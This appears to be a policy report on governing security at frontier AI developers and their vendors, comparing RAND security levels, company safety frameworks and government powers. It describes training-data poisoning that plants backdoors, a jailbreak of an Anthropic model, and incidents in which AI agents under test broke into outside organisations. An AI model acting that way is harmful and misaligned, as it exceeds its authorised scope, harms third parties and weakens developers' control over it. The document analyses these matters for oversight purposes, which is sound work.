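# Who should govern security at frontier AI developers and their compute and data vendors

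## What has to be secured, and what does authority over it consist of?

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds AI models matching or exceeding the most capable in existence. Developers depend on other firms for much of the work. They rent data centres, buy data from companies that collect or write it, and hire outside firms to probe their models and defences. Each of these firms holds something an attacker could use. Security here means protecting models, data and infrastructure against theft, tampering and unauthorised access, and keeping a system under test inside its test environment. Whether a released model is safe for the public to use is a separate question, though the same body may end up deciding both.

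Authority over security at these companies consists of telling them what to protect and how well, checking whether they do, and being able to act when they don't. Different bodies can do these three jobs.

### From the first data to the last test

The assets are easiest to see by following one imaginary model.

A frontier model starts as data. The developer scrapes text from the public web, buys collections from commercial aggregators, and pays data vendors, which are companies that collect, label, write, store or analyse data for it, often through contractors. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) distinguishes the creators of data from the aggregators who assemble it and the users who train on it. One organisation can fill all three roles if it trains on a well-defined collection of its own. With web-scale data, many parties fill these roles,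 and the developer may not know who wrote the text it trains on.

An attacker can exploit that without breaking into anything. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how a security researcher working alone put malicious text into public code repositories. The text ended up in the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. The paper also cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on) in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Frontier models are much larger, so the figure may not apply to them.

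Next the developer's researchers decide how to train the model, and what they know is also an asset. Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023 algorithmic progress halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. These secrets are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some can be explained in a short conversation. They include methods of curating data, so a data vendor presumably learns a few just from the instructions it receives.

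The developer then trains the model in a data centre that belongs to a compute provider, a company that supplies the buildings, chips or cloud service on which developers train and run their models. The model's weights, the numbers it learns during training, are produced on the provider's machines, and whoever copies them has the model. RAND, an American research organisation, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) why a thief would want the weights most. Producing them requires all the expensive inputs to AI development, and training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. Running a stolen copy requires only the model's architecture, which a thief might infer from the weights, and computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). Someone who steals an algorithmic secret still needs chips, data and engineers, but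 can apply the secret to every model they build afterwards.

The development systems around the weights include training infrastructure, code repositories and the tools that log experiments. They are easy to neglect because customers never see them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that a developer may guard its public service with logins, rate limits and monitoring while leaving its internal systems comparatively exposed. Poorly secured access to the computing hardware can put all of these systems at risk. The paper reports that at least two frontier developers have lost research secrets to theft, and suggests that many more cases never became public.

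Finally, the developer brings in a testing vendor, an outside company that evaluates the developer's models or attacks its systems to find weaknesses. Deeper access lets testers find more, but it also lets them leak more. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that a tester may learn how the developer's defences fit together or, in an extreme case, misuse the model. It also warns that a tester working for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

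The test environment must also be secured, both to keep intruders out and to keep the model in. Specialists now treat the risk of a model breaking out as a routine part of their work. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts to rank what the field should do next. The ten most cost-effective items included studying how AI systems might attack the infrastructure that hosts them.

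Theft and tampering are risks at different sets of companies, which matters for governance. Information security distinguishes confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody has altered the system) and availability (it works when people need it). A labelling firm that never sees the weights cannot leak them but can corrupt the data used to train them, and a compute provider could do either. Banerjee and Aarne think that market incentives largely protect availability, because outages immediately cost revenue, and that integrity has received far less attention than theft.

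### How much protection is enough

The usual scale for security against theft comes from RAND, which sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill and defined a security level (SL) for defending against each. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 also meets SL1 to SL3.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Example measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login |
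| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights stay on servers, never on staff devices |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight store |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | Outside production use, weights sit on a completely isolated network |

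The SL4 measure limits the rate of output, on the reasoning that frontier weights run to terabytes while a model's answers are small. If hardware let out one megabyte a second, for example, the model could still answer users, but a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days to leave, which would give defenders time to notice. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about output limits. Some thought them incredibly useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

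That disagreement is typical of the upper end of the scale. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from thinking that the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker to thinking that nothing could seriously hinder a top state's priority operation. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), the first revision of an attempt to turn the level into concrete requirements, concentrates on things that take years to plan, such as buildings and hardware. A developer that rents its data centres cannot supply these alone, so SL5 also requires action from compute providers, even though RAND addressed its measures to developers.

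The scale also covers only the copying of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have added a parallel set of five levels for algorithmic secrets, based mainly on limiting how many people and machines ever hold the complete secret. A developer might reasonably aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on algorithmic secrets. Banerjee and Aarne found no comparable scale for tampering.

A RAND security level such as SL3 becomes mandatory only when someone with authority adopts it in a statute, a purchasing contract or a company's own policy. RAND describes its lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

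### Three powers, and who can hold them

Security authority is the recognised power to set security requirements, verify that companies meet them, or enforce them against companies that do not. A security requirement is a rule or contract term that specifies what a company must protect, against whom, or by what measure. Verification covers audits, inspections, incident reports and automated scans. Enforcement can mean a fine, the loss of a licence or contract, or public exposure.

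The division follows Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), whose *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, another RAND study, compared American security regimes in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They add that whoever holds a power needs the legal authority, expertise and staff to use it. Among the regimes they compared, those with a weak element got less compliance and left more gaps.

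The American electricity grid shows how these powers can be divided between industry and government. After a blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, the power industry formed what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write voluntary standards for itself. Some companies did not fully comply, and NERC had no legal means to make them, so it lobbied for a law. Congress passed one in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. Under that law, the industry body develops the standards, and the federal government approves them and makes them binding. NERC can also penalise companies itself.

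This arrangement is an example of co-regulation, in which an industry body drafts or applies rules that a government agency approves and can enforce. Co-regulation is one form of distributed oversight, which divides the powers among several bodies, such as agencies, buyers, industry groups and auditors. Under centralised oversight, one body sets, verifies and enforces the requirements for all covered companies.

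Whether authority is centralised is independent of whether a government holds it, though people often conflate the two. Mitch and colleagues describe the payment card industry as one where a private consortium both designs and enforces the security standard. A government, meanwhile, can divide its authority among several agencies. Private companies also hold security authority over each other. For example, a developer might write a security clause into its contract with a labelling firm, send in an auditor, and cancel the contract when the audit finds shared passwords. The developer has then set and enforced the requirement, and the auditor has verified compliance, without a regulator being involved.

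### Why the form of a rule decides who can oversee it

Requirements come in different forms, and the choice looks technical until one asks who is supposed to check them.

Prescriptive requirements name the measure a developer must take, such as "Store weights only on servers, and keep all encryption keys in a key management system." Both parts of that example are among RAND's measures for SL2. An inspector with ordinary security training can check whether a developer complies. Most of the hard thinking goes into choosing the measure, and if it is chosen badly, every company will make the same mistake. In interviews by Mitch and colleagues, a security manager liked such rules because they left no doubt about what to do, while a security expert complained that firms tick the boxes and assume they are secure.

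Outcome-based requirements specify a result but not how to achieve it. For example, a rule could require a developer's systems to withstand both a crime syndicate and a disgruntled employee, which is roughly the definition of SL3. Developers can then fit the defences to their own systems and change them as attacks change. But the overseer no longer has a list to check. The developer submits a plan, and someone has to judge whether it would work against an attack that hasn't happened yet. That judgement is partly subjective, as Mitch and colleagues note, and hard to repeat across many companies. It looks harder still at SL4 and above, because an overseer would have to take a side in unresolved disputes among experts.

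Risk-informed requirements demand stronger security for more dangerous models. A rule might require SL4 for a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and SL2 for a model that could not. Several developers have voluntary policies that promise stronger security for more capable models. The overseer must also know what a model can do before it can decide how well the company should guard it, so it must either test the model itself or rely on somebody who has.

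Real regimes usually mix these forms. An AI regime could prescribe the basic measures and set required outcomes for the defence against states, which seems sensible given where experts agree and disagree. But it would still need people who can assess that defence, and they are spread unevenly across the bodies that might hold authority. Some work for testing vendors. Gekker and colleagues rank the development of auditing protocols for AI companies among the ten most important tasks in the field. Three of these researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells audits and attack tests to frontier developers, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the recommendations. One of the three, Dan Lahav, also co-wrote the RAND report that defined the security levels. The conflict doesn't make the recommendations wrong, and RAND had independent reviewers look at the paper with it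 in mind. But an overseer without experts of its own may have to borrow them from companies it ought to be overseeing.

The companies along the chain differ as much as the possible overseers do. A compute provider can hold several developers' weights in one building, while a labelling firm may hold no weights and employ thousands of contractors. A body that could judge one well might know little about what to look for in the other. So who should set the requirements for a developer, the data centre it rents, the firms that supply its data and the outsiders who test its models? And who should check each of them and have the power to punish it?

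## Why not leave security to the developers themselves?

The simplest arrangement would leave all three powers with the developers. Each company would set its own requirements, check its own compliance and decide what its contracts demand of vendors.

Self-interest is the main reason to think developers could govern their own security. A developer whose weights are stolen has paid for a model that a rival can now run for the price of computing power, and its customers may start to worry about their own data. Mitch and colleagues argue that developers already have commercial and reputational reasons to protect their intellectual property, and that many have the money and expertise to do it without government help. A regulator would have to hire that expertise, probably from the same few companies.

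Developers can also change their measures quickly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put five successive versions of its main safety policy into effect between February and July 2026, a period in which a legislature would struggle to pass one law.

That policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is voluntary and covers security as well as the safe use of models. In a review of its first two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the policy had pushed the company to build stronger safeguards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. This is Anthropic's account of its own success, but some of the measures are concrete. Its log of revisions to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 list of the security controls it planned for ASL-3, the third of its "AI Safety Levels". Anthropic called the list non-binding. Staff would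 need a colleague's approval and a hardware key to reach the model weights, and would get only temporary access. The company would also plant fake weights to expose intruders and sweep its premises for listening devices.

Regulation also has drawbacks. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict requirements could keep small companies out of the market, slow down large ones and give an advantage to developers in countries without such rules. There is also little precedent for a security lapse at an AI company seriously harming the public, so a regulator would impose definite burdens to prevent a harm that nobody has measured.

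### Who pays for a theft

Most of the harm from a stolen model may fall on people other than its developer. If criminals use stolen weights to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients suffer, while the developer loses some business. A company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on security, however competent it is. Mitch and colleagues found this reasoning behind the American security rules for chemical plants and nuclear reactors.

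An example with invented numbers shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that a developer with no security spending has a 20% chance of losing its weights, and that spending z million dollars reduces the chance to

0.2 / (1 + 0.1z)

The first $10 million halves the risk, and each further million buys less. Let L be the loss from a theft, also in millions. The developer wants to minimise its spending plus its expected loss:

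z + L × 0.2 / (1 + 0.1z)

It should keep spending until one more million reduces the expected loss by exactly one million, which happens when (1 + 0.1z)² = 0.02L.

Suppose a theft would cost the developer $2 billion. Then (1 + 0.1z)² = 40, where z is security spending in millions of dollars, so the developer spends about $53 million and is left with a 3.2% risk of theft. Now suppose the same theft would also do $18 billion of harm to outsiders. The total loss is then $20 billion and (1 + 0.1z)² = 400, so the best spending for everyone combined is $190 million, which lowers the risk to 1%.

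The extra $137 million would reduce the expected harm to everyone from about $632 million to $200 million, so it would be worth spending for society as a whole. But the developer's own expected loss would fall only from $63 million to $20 million, leaving it about $94 million worse off. Better expertise wouldn't solve this, because a developer that knew the formula exactly would still stop at $53 million. Goodwill might lead a developer to spend the full $190 million, but it would then have to compete with rivals that spent less.

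The case for intervening in this example depends mostly on the assumed $18 billion in outside harm. If that harm were only $2 billion, the best level of security spending would be about $79 million, and the case would be much weaker. Nobody knows the real figure. Mitch and colleagues accept that the choice of regime may depend on how policymakers perceive the risk.

The model also treats the probability of an attack as fixed, whereas real attackers choose their targets. If one developer hardens its systems, a thief may go to another with a similar AI model and weaker defences, so the first developer's spending protects the public less than the formula implies. That seems a reason for common requirements rather than for higher spending by one company. Money alone also can't buy every level of protection, since a developer would probably need government help to reach SL5. A regulator wouldn't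 know the formula either, and could force a developer to spend $190 million on the wrong things.

The biggest omission is probably time, because security measures slow researchers down, and a developer in a race may care more about a lost month than about $50 million. Mitch and colleagues argue that developers may even have a reason not to invest in security if they believe their rivals aren't investing. They cite former employees who described a lax approach to safety and security, driven by the wish to avoid slowing down. The evidence is weaker than the argument, though, because the team conducted only 17 interviews, relatively few of them with people then working at AI developers.

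Security standards differ between companies. According to Mitch and colleagues, the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on at least six different standards and guides, ranging from a US government catalogue of controls to an accountants' audit scheme. The companies also disagreed about which capabilities should trigger stronger security. Some doubted the need for stronger security altogether. In 2023, Meta's chief AI scientist called fears of catastrophe from AI "preposterously ridiculous". Without something like an industry certificate, an outsider can hardly tell which developer has the weakest security.

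*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading developers at roughly SL3, which should stop crime syndicates but not states. It also lists three lapses at Anthropic that spring. A misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview, an unreleased model with strong hacking skills. The company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. On the day Anthropic launched a limited release of Mythos Preview, an unauthorised group reportedly reached the model through a contractor's access. No weights were stolen in these lapses, but they happened at a company that had published more about its security than most, which suggests that detailed promises don't guarantee good basic security.

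### What the companies have promised

METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that eleven of the twelve policies covered the security of model weights, eight set conditions for halting development, and all twelve explained how the company might update the policy.

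Google DeepMind is the clearest of the three leading developers about how much security is enough. Its Frontier Safety Framework matches dangerous capabilities with RAND security levels and gives reasons for each match. But the framework only "recommends" these levels, and leaves updates to unspecified "appropriate corporate governance bodies". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared all twelve policies and found that Google DeepMind uses discretionary phrasing more heavily than Meta does.

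For a model with "High" capability, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires security controls during development and independent security audits. For a "Critical" model, which could create an entirely new kind of severe threat, OpenAI promises further safeguards during development even if it never plans to release the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats this as a useful exception among developers' policies, since a developer's most dangerous models may be those it uses only internally. The commentary adds that a developer might never test some internal models, in which case nothing would trigger these safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI described its measures for High models in detail but not those for Critical models. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, but OpenAI's leadership can decide without it, and the board can reverse leadership's decision.

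In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For models that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, it also promises to log all critical development work, use AI to search the logs for threats, and complete research projects on stopping the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic thinks such models probably need security roughly in line with SL4, but it lists SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry and writes that it "cannot commit" to following those recommendations unilaterally.

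Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, but no government, customer or vendor has to agree to it. About once a year a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the security works.

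### How Anthropic rewrote its promise

Anthropic promised more in the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it described as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 it replaced this version with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause and had moved SL4 to the industry recommendations, but had not lowered any protection already in place.

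Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the highest levels of protection alone, and Anthropic cited RAND's judgement on SL5 to support this. Anthropic adds in its new policy that if one developer pauses while others go ahead, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development.

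This is the racing argument again, and it is convenient for Anthropic, which is itself in the race and gets to keep developing. It also weakens the case for self-regulation, because Anthropic had tried harder than most companies to bind itself and concluded that it couldn't do so alone. Anthropic now writes that the best way to implement its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers.

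Anthropic still commits to delaying models at the threshold for automated research in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match such a model, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures are at least as good. Neither commitment applies if rivals are close behind and one of them is careless, which is when a binding promise would matter most. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

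*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that gives its author's personal views and not Anthropic's, suggests that people who felt betrayed by Anthropic's rewrite of the policy may have misread the earlier versions. It points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. This is a fair defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it also shows the weakness of any promise that a company can release itself from.

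A smaller revision shows this more clearly, because it concerned security alone. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Eight days later Anthropic announced it was activating ASL-3. It reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. This reasoning may well be right, but the company that had to meet the standard also decided, days before applying it, which attackers it could ignore.

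### Grading the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, working at the research organisation SaferAI, tried to measure how much the twelve frameworks commit developers to. They scored each framework from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary) on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two more reviewed everything. The team then combined the scores, weighting the criteria by importance.

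Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched its best peer on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores are low partly because the benchmark, which the team calls aspirational, covers practices that AI companies haven't had decades to develop. The gap between the companies' scores and 54% is harder to excuse, because at least one company had already made each commitment needed to reach 54%.

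Security scores varied more than those for any other kind of protection, and had little to do with the overall ranking:

| Company | Overall score | Security measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 40% |
| Meta | 21% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 49% |
| Amazon | 18% | 74% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% |

Amazon came first because it described its security infrastructure in nearly three pages, down to the encryption standards. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". A separate criterion covered whether each company had defined how much security would be enough. Meta scored 75% on this criterion, though it described few measures for reaching its stated goal. OpenAI described measures but didn't define what they had to achieve, and scored 10%. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described any substantial process for outsiders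 to verify that their measures were sufficient, and each scored 25% for it.

These grades are for documents, so a company with excellent security but a short framework would score badly, while one that broke detailed promises would score well. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its test results despite promising to share them. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company that came third overall, to write its framework. The assessment covers Anthropic's policy of May 2025, so the 34% includes credit for a pausing commitment that no longer exists.

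The scores also leave out companies that hadn't published a framework. Six developers, including Mistral and Zhipu, promised to publish one after an international summit in Seoul in 2024 but hadn't done so by the time of the team's assessment. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the pledge. Self-regulation covers only the companies that volunteer, and attackers can target the others.

### What the companies did after July 2026

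In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. The developers' responses are probably the best available evidence on how self-regulation works under pressure.

Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training, halted external cyber tests and moved staff to security work. The companies made these decisions themselves within weeks, faster than most regulators could have written a rule. If voluntary commitments were only publicity, it would be hard to explain why two competing companies slowed their own work.

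The developers acted only after their models had attacked outsiders. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI took until 20 July to find that its own agents had probably carried it out. The developers also decided what to pause and when to restart it, without needing outside approval.

The developer in the worked example might also have chosen the pauses itself. A public break-in raises a company's own expected loss by damaging its reputation and inviting lawsuits and regulation, so a purely selfish company would respond by spending more on security. It's much less clear that a developer would stop training over a weakness that only its own staff knew about. A spy who copies the weights and keeps quiet may never cause a public incident, so that kind of theft puts much less pressure on a developer to act.

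## Who can set and enforce security requirements today?

Catching weak security before it leads to a public incident requires someone outside the developer who has the right to ask how well it protects its models. By December 2026, several governments had that right, and a few could penalize developers whose answers were unsatisfactory. Most of these governments relied on laws written for other purposes.

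| Power | Who holds it | Companies covered | Does it reach security itself? | Maximum penalty | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce Department | Any company that deals in controlled items | Partly: who gets access, not how to protect it | $1 million and 20 years in prison per criminal violation | Order to Anthropic, June 2026 |
| US consumer protection law | Federal Trade Commission | Most companies, vendors included | Only through unfair or deceptive conduct | Usually no fine for a first violation; over $50,000 for each breach of a later order | Subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, October 2026 |
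| US testing before release | Commerce Department and other agencies | Developers that agree | Mainly tests what models can do | None | In use, on unpublished terms |
| White House accord | The signatories themselves | Six companies | Partly: keeping models from breaking into other systems | None | First deadline 31 December 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | Large developers | Yes: they must publish and follow security practices | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
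| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general | Large developers | Yes, in a similar way | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Developers of the most capable models on the EU market | Yes: "adequate" cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| UK data protection law | Information Commissioner's Office | Any company that handles personal data | Only for personal data | 4% of worldwide turnover or £17.5 million, whichever is higher | Enquiries to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta |

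The US federal government has shown that it can take a frontier model off the market overnight, but no federal statute specifies how developers must protect their models.

### An export order from the Commerce Department

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it would need a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic would face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos that Anthropic had blocked from doing cybersecurity work. Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter, and The Straits Times published its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

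The letter gave no reason for the restrictions. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces them to a jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards, which an Amazon researcher found in Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials, in effect reporting a customer to the government, since Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon.

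Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone the same night. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department had lifted its restrictions on both models by 30 June, after a review.

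The worry in June was misuse of a released model, not theft or tampering, but the same power could be used to improve security. An order that bars foreign employees from a model is a crude form of personnel screening. A testing vendor with one foreign analyst would presumably have needed a licence before that analyst could access Fable 5.

It is less clear whether the power would survive in court. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", a notice that one company needs a licence for particular exports. He cited one legal ground that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and another that allows controls where an item might reach a foreign military intelligence service.

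Mayer Brown doubts several steps in this reasoning. The department had previously claimed control over model weights, but never over a model as such. It had also told companies in three published opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology changes hands. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, such as China and Russia, whereas the letter covered all foreigners. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, has sued to overturn the order.

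Even if the courts uphold it, the order is a poor way to set security requirements. It didn't specify which safeguards would satisfy the department, and when Lutnick relaxed it he wrote only that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. Other developers learned that the government could stop them, but not how to avoid that. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish the technical thresholds that worry it, using a category that export law already reserves for new technologies. That would come closer to a rule that companies could follow in advance.

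Export controls also bind some compute companies directly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule targeting a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later the department added Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, and six other firms from the region to its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to them. These measures control who may use the chips, but they don't require a data centre to guard the weights of a developer that rents from it.

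### Voluntary tests that are hard to refuse

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests models by agreement with their developers. It can neither compel a company to submit a model nor fine a company for refusing.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 expanded voluntary testing. It directed agencies to write a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that this does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). The White House finalised the framework in August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) says it covers the hacking capabilities of advanced models. The text was still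 secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

In practice the arrangement may be less voluntary than it looks, because a company that watched Anthropic lose two products in an evening has good reason to agree to a voluntary test. On the day Lutnick relaxed the order to Anthropic, another developer announced that it had previewed its new models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group whose names it had shared with officials. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, makes the stronger claim that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". It doesn't list the blocked models, so "regularly" is hard to check.

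If this is right, officials can block releases even though no statute describes that power. A developer can't easily appeal a request, and the public can't tell whether the testers check how the company protects its weights or only what the model can do.

### Could consumer protection law enforce a security promise?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. It has used this authority against firms that failed to reasonably secure consumers' data, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. In mid-October 2026 the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. It also reportedly intends to question senior executives under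 oath.

The FTC's past security cases protected people whose data had leaked, so stolen model weights don't fit them very well. When someone steals a model, the developer is the first victim, and the public suffers only if the thief uses it to cause harm. The agency would have to argue that a developer's weak security is unfair to people who may never have been its customers.

Deception may be easier to prove, because a developer that publishes a security policy and then ignores it has arguably misled customers who relied on it. The FTC might therefore be able to enforce some of the promises that developers call voluntary. But this would mostly expose the companies that promise the most, which would give other companies a reason to keep their policies vague. Amazon's three pages on its security infrastructure contain many claims that an investigator could test, while xAI's single line about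 "appropriate" standards contains almost none.

The FTC's authority extends beyond developers. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports, citing an unnamed source who spoke to Axios, that the agency will later send subpoenas to third-party organisations. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes those recipients as AI companies. Neither article names them, so it's unclear whether they include vendors.

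### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company monitors its models' capabilities and behavior and makes sure that they don't break into other systems. An internal team tests whether these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator tests them again. An independent board committee hears from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The government doesn't appoint an auditor or set a common testing method. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* adds that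 companies don't have to publish the results.

These controls cover one part of security, the containment of a model, which failed in July. They mostly monitor the model rather than the people who might want to steal it, so an auditor could find no fault with how a company contains its agents while an industrial spy was copying its weights.

The accord had no timetable for two months. On 3 December officials met the signatories and agreed on some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. The dates make it easier for outsiders to judge whether a company is keeping to the accord, for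 example by checking whether it has an auditor on 31 December. A company that misses that deadline will face embarrassment but won't be fined.

The officials came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump created on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a member. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing in the early announcements that gave the force a role in enforcing the accord. The force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to review risks and existing laws. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the force was chartered to address threats without overregulation. Clayton has said that existing consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with harms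 from AI.

Clayton has also described his task force as closer to a police officer. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force is considering whether to make developers report incidents. Clayton said that after Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing, the government told the company to help the affected bodies patch their systems. An instruction from the director of national intelligence presumably has some influence even without a statute. But it comes after the damage, and compliance depends on the company wanting to stay on good terms with the administration.

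### What Congress might add

Several pending bills would replace this reliance on goodwill with legal requirements. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the MONITOR Act, a revised FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones.

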